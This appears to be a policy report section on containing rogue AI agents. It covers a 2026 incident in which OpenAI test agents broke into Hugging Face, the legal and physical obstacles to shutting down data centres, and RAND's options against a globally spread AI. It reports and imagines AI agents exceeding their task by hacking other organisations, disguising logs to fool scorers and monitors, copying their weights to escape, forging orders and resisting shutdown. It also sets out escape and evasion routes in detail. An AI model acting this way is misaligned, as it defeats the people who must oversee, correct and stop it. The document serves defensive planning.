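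### A security failure or a warning of worse

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see these incidents mainly as security failures. They argue that companies had neglected known methods of controlling agents that would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They would put extra money into security measures for AI agents, known as control, before alignment. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and build defences against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

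Kapoor and Narayanan also take some comfort in the fact that the public learned about rogue agents, and reacted fiercely, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. If dangerous abilities continue to arrive gradually, companies and governments will have failures to learn from before the worst ones happen. Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that control is solved, and they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

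OpenAI's timeline supports much of their case. The company left its monitors off, let a suspicious test continue, and failed to tell the people making the repair what its staff had seen. A better-run company with the same agents would probably have stopped them in June.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the AI safety community takes a more pessimistic view of the incident, expecting alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, and later incidents to become more common and more damaging. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models could already cause a loss of control.

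The way OpenAI caught these agents gives some support to this reading. They crashed a server, set off alarms and wrote down their plans, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. The alert on 19 July was not about Hugging Face, so if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. It probably would have learned eventually, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

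The agents tried to deceive the automated scorer, partly by disguising the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful disguises, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors read, so the two accounts may describe different records. Either way, an agent that learns to fool an automated scorer may be learning methods that would also work against an automated monitor.

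Known incidents cannot show how many others went unnoticed. The best evidence is a search described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which it found only in August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

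This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view, because at least one leading company seems to have had no large backlog of hidden disasters. But the search relied on one AI model to judge the behaviour of others, and it could only find incidents that left traces in the transcripts.

Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack with known methods. But the attack is weaker evidence about how well those methods will work on later systems. Monitoring would have worked well in July partly because the agents were noisy and wrote openly about what they were doing. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism depends on detection improving at least as fast as agents do. In July, the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, and OpenAI's alert came a week later.

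### An easy case to contain

OpenAI wanted to stop these agents, and they were running on its own machines, so it did not need a court order, force or another government's help. Nobody disputed its right to switch off its own model, and doing so carried no risk of a wider conflict. OpenAI's main failure was acting too late.

The agents were also trying to pass a test, not to keep themselves running, and many stopped because their runs ended. OpenAI's technical report describes no theft of the model's weights, so switching off OpenAI's copies was enough. It would not have been enough if agents had copied the weights to rented machines abroad. Even though every copy was apparently on its own systems, OpenAI took ten days to find the last one.

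Hugging Face had less control over OpenAI's agents than OpenAI did, but it reacted faster. It could defend its servers without knowing who was attacking them, and it reportedly did so within two days of noticing the intrusion. This protected Hugging Face but could not stop the agents at their source, and they went on to attack OpenAI itself.

A government would have struggled to act any sooner. Neither company knew until 20 July that the agents behind the break-in were OpenAI's, so for nine days even an official with the power to order a shutdown would not have known where to send the order. OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, when its staff knew the agents were OpenAI's but let them continue. A reckless developer might let its agents continue even after seeing the damage, and someone else would then have to force it to stop.

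## Whether US authorities could cut a data centre's power

If a developer could not or would not stop its own system, a government might try to cut power to the machines running it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law. The paper considers only American data centres where models are in use, and treats a power cut as the last of six steps.

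| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
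| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised |
| Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the data centre's operator | Officials must reach many private companies, and one missed connection is enough to fail |
| Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

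Cutting the power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise step. It becomes relevant if the developer refuses to act, cannot act, or has lost control of its monitoring and passwords, or if people take too long to agree that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause all of these failures at once by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

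### An agent on rented machines

In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues therefore use a milder example. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, where many companies keep their computers in one building. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments labelled as consulting fees.

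The firm's monitoring shows nothing because the agent feeds it false logs. Cancelling the agent's credentials doesn't work because the agent has created more through the firm's billing account, and nobody has a full list. The developer can't shut the model down because its licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines.

The other three steps could also fail, for the reasons in the table. The building's operator might fear a lawsuit if it cut off a paying tenant without a court order. Several carriers may serve the building, and the legal powers to make them disconnect it are untested or poorly suited to the purpose. The utility could cut power to the whole building, but the generators would start, and if they failed, every other tenant's computers would shut down too.

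Of these parties, the operator is the most useful to give an order to, because it can switch off one tenant's machines and leave the rest running. Colgan and colleagues similarly think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if companies do not act voluntarily, and they call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop".

### Finding the machines

Officials need to know where a system is running before they can order its power cut. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that very capable systems run across many computers, so no single switch would turn one off. The sites that could run such a system are also smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could train it. After the Hugging Face break-in, it took nine days just to establish whose agents were responsible.

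A register of data centres would help. In July 2026 federal regulators ordered NERC, which writes reliability rules for the North American grid, to draw up its first enforceable standards for data centres by the end of the year. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes draft rules under which owners and operators of sites that use at least 50 MW would have to register. Officials would then know whom to call about the largest sites. But one copy of Kimi K3 needs only about 42 kilowatts, so a site just below the limit could run roughly 1,200 copies without registering.

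### Data centres that kept running

Large data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators, which take over when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, has recorded at least three such events in Virginia since 2024.

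The largest was on 22 July 2026, when part of a power line in northern Virginia came loose. The voltage changed suddenly, and nearby data centres automatically switched to their generators. The drop in demand pushed the voltage up, which made more data centres switch about a minute later. In total, about 3,800 MW of demand left the grid, more than three times what New Carlisle can supply to its computing hardware. The data centres reconnected within 30 minutes.

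In the July 2024 event they stayed off for longer. Power Magazine reports that about 1,260 MW of demand did not return for hours. Equipment inside the data centres typically switched to backup power after three voltage disturbances in a minute and stayed on it until someone reconnected the equipment by hand.

The 2026 event suggests that disconnecting one large site need not endanger the grid. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, without significant reliability problems. But a disconnected data centre can keep its computers running on generators, so officials would also have to get the generators switched off, or block fuel deliveries and wait for the tanks to run dry.

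Some new sites will hardly use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that would generate most of their own electricity, with about 10,600 MW of announced capacity. To stop one of these, officials might have to shut off its gas, and even that might not be enough. A small off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel in July when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours.

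### Emergency powers made for heatwaves

The federal government already has emergency powers over electricity, but the Energy Department has generally used them, through "202(c)" orders, to let power stations run as much as they can during heatwaves and cold snaps (Spotlight PA, 2026).

In 2026 the department also applied its emergency powers to data centres. In July it told those on the East Coast to use backup generators so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An October order lets an electricity distributor direct large customers to do the same if necessary (Combs 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Such orders free up electricity for other people while the data centres keep working, so an order of this kind against a rogue agent would leave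 it running on diesel generators.

Officials could argue that an agent attacking the grid was itself an electricity emergency and use the same law to order a complete shutdown, though that would be a new use of the law. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) notes that nobody wrote the rules for a case in which software in one building endangers people thousands of miles away.

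A president could also act first and defend the decision later. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled about eight weeks later that he had needed authority from Congress. A court might likewise strike down an order to cut a data centre's power, but only after the order had achieved its purpose. The order would work only if the operator and the utility obeyed, and their lawyers might advise them not to.

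The government might also be reluctant to give the order. In June 2026 the Justice Department intervened on the side of the AI company xAI in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense called the site critical to national security. Officials who depend on a system for military work have a reason to wait for more evidence before turning it off.

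### How fast a shutdown would have to be

Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up elsewhere before people can detect the move and issue an order. They add that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. The small program that directs an agent can move more easily than a frontier model, which needs dozens of powerful chips to run.

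Copying the model would not take long, though. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 come to 2.8 trillion bytes, or 2.24 × 10^13 bits. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, copying them would take

2.24 × 10^13 ÷ 10^10 = 2,240 seconds,

or about 37 minutes. At a tenth of that speed it would take a little over six hours. Even a court order that arrived within a day would be too late for a system that had started copying itself and had somewhere to go.

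Officials should therefore cut the network before the power. If they cut the power first, the switch to generators could alert the system and leave it hours to copy itself. A power cut is most useful against a system that is already offline or cannot find enough chips elsewhere.

### Emergency planning in the United States and China

Better preparation could save some of this time. In a July 2025 RAND report, Somani and colleagues found gaps in detection, escalation and containment. Detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Companies' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to raising the alarm. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough to contain the model.

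Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control and how to recognise it. Developers would write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast containment measures. Governments would track compute better, protect whistleblowers and consider making incident reports compulsory. OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after the June alert supports the advice on escalation. Most of these measures would strengthen the steps that developers control, but an official facing an unwilling data centre operator would still need legal authority.

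China has a more developed emergency system to build on. Chinese law divides any emergency into four phases (preparation, monitoring, response and recovery), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the November 2025 paper *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. Guidelines from September 2025 apply the four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. But China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

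Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators make developers test for catastrophic dangers and commit in advance to safeguards that take effect when a model crosses a set threshold. They compare this to making buildings fire-resistant, as opposed to providing fire escapes. They want these commitments to be binding, and point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

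They also suggest some emergency measures. Cloud companies would watch their machines for signs of an AI system copying itself, and could suspend its access to hardware. Developers would cut off internal as well as public access to a critically dangerous model. Everyone involved would rehearse past incidents and near misses.

Chinese regulators acted quickly when the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, restricting its use in government agencies and state-owned companies because of worries about data security. This is limited evidence of how China would handle a rogue agent, because a state can restrict its own agencies and companies more easily than it can shut down a private data centre.

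### Two proposed kill switches

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down, suspend or shut down its AI system after determining that a qualifying incident had occurred. Such incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. To avoid delay, the bill puts legal challenges after the shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

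The bill would do little in the Brown example. It applies to companies that offer a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it probably would not cover a mid-sized firm. The model's developer might be covered but has no control over the rented machines, and the bill gives the Secretary no power over data centre operators or utilities. The bill probably also would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never offered that model to customers. The Secretary could widen the definitions only by making a new rule.

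A company that ignored the order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. To impose them, the government would have to either give the company notice and a hearing or ask the Attorney General to sue. So if the company refused to comply, the government would end up in court anyway.

*Alex Sobel's amendment* to a British cybersecurity bill would allow regulations that give a minister last-resort powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. Computer Weekly reports that the campaign group Control AI backs the amendment. Tim Clement-Jones has proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Such powers would suit the Brown example better, because the minister could give orders to a data centre's operator regardless of who had built or rented the AI system.

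Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The British amendment is open to this criticism because a minister's order has no effect until someone at the site switches off the right machines and keeps the generators from restarting them. The American bill requires companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down only the systems they operate.

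The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes building kill switches into AI systems. Hackers or a rogue system could take over a remote switch and turn off computers that hospitals or air traffic controllers rely on. Controls that staff operate by hand at the site would be slower but much harder to hijack.

### Courts, owners and compensation

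A government that shuts down a data centre on its own territory has a much better claim to legitimacy than a foreign government that sabotages or bombs it. The owner is subject to the same laws as the officials, and can challenge them in court and seek compensation. Voters can remove a government that abuses its authority. A domestic shutdown also carries little risk of war, unless the site belongs to another state or does important work for one.

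These protections take time, but some of them can come after the shutdown. American judges can already issue a temporary order without hearing the other side if the government has a legal ground for requesting one. A new law could provide that ground and make each order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it. This would limit the harm from a false alarm or from a president who wanted to punish a company for political reasons.

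Compensation could make shutdowns faster and fairer. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but government lawyers could argue that stopping a dangerous machine for a week takes nothing from its owner. The data centre's other tenants would have a stronger moral claim to compensation, because they did nothing to cause the emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act has no compensation clause. If it covered operators' losses and protected them from lawsuits, they would have less reason to wait for a judge's ruling.

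### Powers to grant in advance

Congress would have to give a named official the authority to order data centre operators to switch off particular machines, along with any backup supply that kept them running. The official would also need authority to make carriers cut a site's network connections immediately, and access to cloud companies' customer records to find the machines. Authority over utilities and fuel suppliers would be a last resort. The law would also have to specify what evidence is enough to justify an order, who takes over if the official is unavailable, and how an operator can tell a genuine order from one an AI system has forged.

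Contracts could provide some of this authority. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that local governments approve a data centre's energy supply only if they keep the right to reduce or cut it in an emergency, such as a heatwave. A similar clause could cover AI emergencies and require the operator to turn off its generators too. The owner would have agreed to the clause before building, so there would be less to dispute in court. Existing sites would need a new law or a renegotiated contract. Sites that generate their own electricity would need the clause in the permits for their gas supply.

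## RAND's options against an AI spread across the world

According to Colgan and colleagues, a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. It would do little against a hostile AI with copies in dozens of countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Vermeer asks what the United States could do about such a system on its own and at short notice. He considers three options: setting off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, shutting down the internet, and using other AI systems against the rogue one. He leaves out power cuts and other local measures, as well as missile strikes and microwave weapons, because they would be hard to use worldwide.

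He assumes the AI is spreading around the world, is probably about to cause a catastrophe, and can keep running without people to maintain it. No known system fits this description, though parts of it are becoming easier to believe. In a test described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, copied itself across four machines on three continents, using a different security flaw to break in each time. The paper adds that current systems may have no lasting motive to do this. The Associated Press's *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that experts increasingly think an AI could break away and follow its own agenda. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Steckler doubts that this year's incidents are steps towards an AI overthrowing governments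 by force.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude sends out an electromagnetic pulse. The fastest part of the pulse creates sudden high voltages in wires and antennas. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna picks up about 500 volts, which could destroy the small components attached to it. Longer cables pick up more, and a slower part of the pulse can cripple power lines.

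Walls weaken the pulse, however. A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the field inside to a tenth, so the same antenna would pick up about 50 volts. Large computing sites may have especially good shielding, so the pulse could leave the AI's hardware working and destroy equipment in homes and clinics. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off a weapon.

One explosion would affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would get more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take

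0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Bigger bombs would not make the pulse much stronger. The US would also have to wait after each explosion for the atmosphere to recover, and nobody knows how long that takes.

The pulses could cut off electricity, communications and computing over huge areas, and people would need all three to keep fighting the AI. If the AI recovered from backups or controlled shielded robots, the attack would mainly have weakened its opponents. Other nuclear powers would see American warheads exploding above them and might assume a nuclear war had begun. Vermeer thinks even partner countries might retaliate. He concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting the power would probably be better where officials know which sites to target.

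### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself and keep its copies from working together. The internet is made up of about 200,000 separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the companies that own the internet's backbone all withdrew their routes at once, nearly everything would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, nobody publishes a list of them, and automatic monitoring might reverse the change.

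The domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, might be easier to disable. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run its 13 root servers. If all 13 stopped, records stored on other servers would keep most names working for about a day. A capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so disabling the system might cut off people but leave the AI connected.

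Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder to evade, but the internet has more than 1,000 exchanges where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks closing the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. He thinks a complete physical shutdown couldn't be done in time to help, partly because private links and satellites would still work.

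Gruetzemacher points out that a shutdown doesn't have to be complete to disrupt an AI. Slower connections would hinder the copying of large models most. At 10 million bits a second, the weights of Kimi K3 would take 26 days to copy, while those of Qwen3.6-27B, which is about a hundredth of the size, would take six hours. Copies of either model could still send each other short messages almost instantly. A partial shutdown might therefore delay a frontier model's spread by weeks but do little to stop existing copies from coordinating.

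Shutting down the internet would severely harm people, because banks, traffic control, emergency services and factories all depend on it. A country that lost its connections because of an American decision might treat the shutdown as an attack, though the risk of nuclear war would be far lower than with explosions in space. Vermeer thinks a shutdown is unlikely to be fully effective. At best it would contain the AI, and people would still have to remove the copies without using the internet to organise the work.

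### Sending AI after the AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tools that could follow the rogue AI onto the machines it had taken over. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto those machines and keep the processors busy with useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI too little computing power to act. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

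The vermin would have to keep changing so that the rogue AI could not wipe them out. Vermeer treats a built-in off switch as desirable but optional, because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Without a switch, people might defeat the AI but still have another self-copying program on the world's computers. The vermin would also slow everything else on the machines they entered, including the software of hospitals and power companies.

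A hunter AI would have to break into machines, defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that a system restricted enough to be safe might be too restricted to win, and Gruetzemacher thinks a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. A hunter that waited for a person to approve each new machine it entered would soon fall behind agents as fast as the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Without that approval step, it would be a second powerful AI acting on its own across the internet.

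The hunter AI's main advantage would be computing power. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal capacity from machines whose owners were trying to keep it out. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control. The advantage in computing power is also the best reason to hope that careful developers could contain a careless developer's AI. But it would matter less if that AI were much more capable, perhaps because its developer had skipped the tests that slowed everyone else down.

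The careful developers would also have to trust their own hunter AI. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that most existing safeguards depend on assumptions about attackers' resources and abilities that become less reliable as AI agents improve. It therefore recommends that defenders train agents to attack. That training is itself dangerous, since the break-in at Hugging Face began with a test of hacking skill. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests studying rogue AI in realistic environments on a computer with no outside connection. Developers could test a hunter AI this way, though a good result would not prove that it would behave well on the open internet.

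Next, the hunter would need to get into other people's machines. A rogue AI might have repaired the flaws it used to get in, so the hunter would need to find others. Inside the United States, a court could authorise the break-in, as one did in 2021 when it let the FBI remove hackers' tools from hundreds of private servers without asking the owners first. But no American court can authorise break-ins to computers in China or Brazil, and a government that found an American hacking program on its networks might not believe that the program was there only to delete a rogue AI.

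The hunter would also have to recognise its target. If the rogue AI were a copy of an open-weight model, thousands of companies might be running identical weights for ordinary work. The hunter would have to tell rogue copies from legitimate ones by their behaviour, so it could not identify a dormant copy and might shut down a hospital's software by mistake.

Even a simple program of this kind can do damage. In 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers to delete a harmful worm called Blaster and install Microsoft's repair. It scanned for new machines so heavily that it clogged networks, including the US Navy's. A hunter/killer AI could do worse because it could plan. If its makers told it to remove every copy, it might resist being switched off while any could remain. The rogue AI might also deceive it, or take it over and use its access.

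Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but highly speculative. In a more limited version that looks safer, cloud companies could agree in advance to install a defensive AI that searched only their own machines and could suspend suspicious programs but not delete them. The AI would have access and legal authority without hacking, and people could reverse its mistakes. It would not reach computers whose owners had refused it, so a reckless developer could keep it out unless the law required developers to install it.

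The order of the measures matters too. Vermeer suggests sending in AI tools first, then restricting the internet, and using nuclear pulses only as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would contain the AI first and then use hunters to remove what remained, because hunters can't immediately cut off the networks and power the AI depends on. If the AI were spreading fast, Gruetzemacher's order would stop it sooner. But hunters can't travel over a network that is down, so people would have to carry them to isolated machines or reconnect those machines a few at a time.

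### Finding out who attacked

Officials might have to choose among such measures before they knew that an AI was responsible. RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise put participants in that position by having them play the president's senior national security advisers for two hours. Smith and colleagues, including Vermeer, ran it four times starting in spring 2025 with 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts.

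In the first round, an unexplained cyberattack hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to stop any Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If an uncontrolled AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The US could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If officials wrongly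 blamed China, they might start a war with a country whose help they needed, and if they wrongly blamed a rogue AI, they might share their defensive plans with the attacker.

Participants also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive action. That would be especially dangerous while they were still unsure who was responsible.

Tracing an AI to its source would not show whether anyone controlled it. A system that escaped from a careless Chinese laboratory might attack American targets from Chinese machines without orders from Beijing. The best response would then be to work with China, even though the evidence pointed there. Investigators would therefore need to know who built the system, whether it was following anyone's orders, and whether its developer could still stop it. Participants in the exercise were given the answer within a week, faster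 than OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the July break-in.

Some steps made sense whoever was responsible. Participants wanted to strengthen the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a way to counterattack and suggested measures ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, since people might also destroy machines the country needed.

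Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This partly reflects the design of the scenario, in which the agents spread worldwide before anyone identified them. RAND has since helped run exercises using the same method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members.

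### Matching the response to the danger

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, first separates situations in which people could regain control, though only with great sacrifice, from those in which they could not. People need a response plan for the first kind, but the only useful work on the second is to make it less likely beforehand.

The framework then separates hostile AI systems from accidents. In an accident, many systems with no hostile aim might interact so quickly that they drain money or electricity supplies before people can step in. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like the rules that halt share trading when prices crash. If a circuit breaker itself fails, the systems should be disconnected by default. A hostile AI would adapt to whatever people did, so officials would authorise increasingly severe measures against it and keep each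 one in place until they confirmed the threat was gone.

| Class of response | Hostile AI | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating systems, countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human approval at set points |
| 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Shutting down networks and computing, with international help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, limits on computing |
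| 2: emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

The table puts countermeasure AI in the mildest class, but elsewhere Gruetzemacher places Vermeer's tools in Class 1. Class 1 fits better, because countermeasure AI would enter machines around the world.

As a rule, officials should use a class of measures once the damage from the AI roughly equals the damage the measures would do. Both amounts would be very hard to estimate in a crisis. Gruetzemacher would also require very high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, but admits that officials might not reach that confidence quickly.

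The best time to act against a hostile AI depends on how capable it is and how far it has spread. Gruetzemacher identifies a short period after a very capable system escapes, when it still depends on a few computers that people can find. Vermeer's options mostly apply later, when the system has backups in many places. Less capable agents can also be hard to remove if there are enough of them, and the Qwen test suggests that this kind of spread may come first.

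Containing the AI would not eliminate it. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a hostile AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when people are lifting the restrictions. The weights of Kimi K3, spread across 100,000 devices, would take up only about 28 megabytes on each. The AI would run very slowly on such devices, so it would probably look for better hardware, which might expose it. The surest remedy would be to leave the networks off until people had replaced the equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would accept this after anything short of a near-extinction.

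### Preparations that would improve the odds

Gruetzemacher's proposals for resilience would keep some physical controls beyond an AI's reach. Robots could have a check built into their hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. Power stations could have shutdown controls that staff operate by hand and no software can override. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to related RAND work, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against one that obeyed a malicious owner. They would also reduce the threat from dangerous open models, because they would not depend on who was running the model.

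Other preparations would make a shutdown less harmful. Stocks of food and medicine, backup power and ways to run essential services without the internet would save lives during an emergency. Officials would then have less reason to delay, and by Gruetzemacher's rule they could act earlier in the incident. These preparations would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a natural disaster. Steckler similarly argues that many measures against more immediate dangers from AI would also reduce the extreme ones, and would be more acceptable to officials who dismiss talk of a takeover.

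Gruetzemacher hopes that good preparation would also deter a hostile AI, because the AI could not be confident that its plan would work. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* doubts that an uncontrolled AI would respond to threats of retaliation. Both could be right, since a system that did not care about punishment might still drop a plan that was likely to fail. But Gruetzemacher warns that an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

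To attribute an attack faster, participants in the RAND exercise wanted a team that could quickly capture and analyse an unknown AI, probably with help from the companies that build such systems. They also wanted communications that would survive the attack and a private channel to Beijing. The channel looks especially valuable because it would cost little and would help both to contain an AI and to avoid a war. Officials would have to set it up before a crisis, since China would have little reason to trust an unfamiliar American official who called to say that no one was to blame for a cyberattack.

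Vermeer also wants governments to plan together so that each could act quickly on its own territory. Simultaneous local shutdowns would do less damage than a pulse or a global internet shutdown, and would not require one country to break into another's machines. Gruetzemacher's framework includes little about how to arrange this and nothing about how to detect and verify an incident. Gruetzemacher does accept, however, that no country could manage a widely spread AI without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty.

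Gruetzemacher expects that, without major new regulation, only developers will be able to stop a hostile AI while the problem is still confined to one data centre. Under the framework, developers would therefore write their own plans for reporting alarming behaviour and shutting systems down automatically. A reckless developer is the least likely to write or follow such a plan, so governments would have to require one and check that it worked.

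## When acting early is worth its cost: a worked calculation

A government that suspects a developer of recklessness can stop the project early, or wait and rely on containing the system if it escapes. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Its inputs are illustrative, in arbitrary units of harm, because nobody has measured them. The calculation is useful for showing how much an input has to change before the other option becomes better.

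### The break-even point

Let p be the chance that the project gets out of control. If it does, responders try to contain it and succeed with chance r. The attempt causes a loss R, which includes the harm from their own shutdowns. If they fail, the world suffers a further loss L. The average loss if the project gets out of control is therefore R + (1 − r) × L.

Prevention removes a share s of this danger. It has a direct cost C and a chance e of starting a war, which would cost W. Acting early is worth it when

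s × p × (R + (1 − r) × L) > C + e × W.

Suppose p = 0.05, s = 0.5, r = 0.9, R = 10 and L = 1,000. The benefit of prevention is

0.5 × 0.05 × (10 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 2.75.

Suppose also that a war would cost 300. A mild measure, such as refusing to sell the developer chips, might have a direct cost of 1 and a 0.1% chance of starting a war. Its expected cost is 1.3, so it is worth taking. A military strike with a direct cost of 2 and a 10% chance of starting a war has an expected cost of 32, which is far too much. The chance of war accounts for 30 of that, and it would have to fall below 0.25% for the strike to break even.

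| Chance of escape (p) | Chance that response works (r) | Benefit of prevention | Mild measure, cost 1.3 | Strike, cost 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 2.75 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 22.75 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 11 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 91 | Worth it | Worth it |

The strike is worthwhile only if an escape is fairly likely and responders would probably fail. Even then, the result is fragile because it assumes that a strike removes half the danger. Mazarr doubts that the US or China could destroy enough of the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons. If a strike removed only a tenth of the danger, its benefit would fall from 91 to 18. If a war between nuclear powers were as bad as losing control of the system, W would also be 1,000 and the strike's expected harm would be 102.

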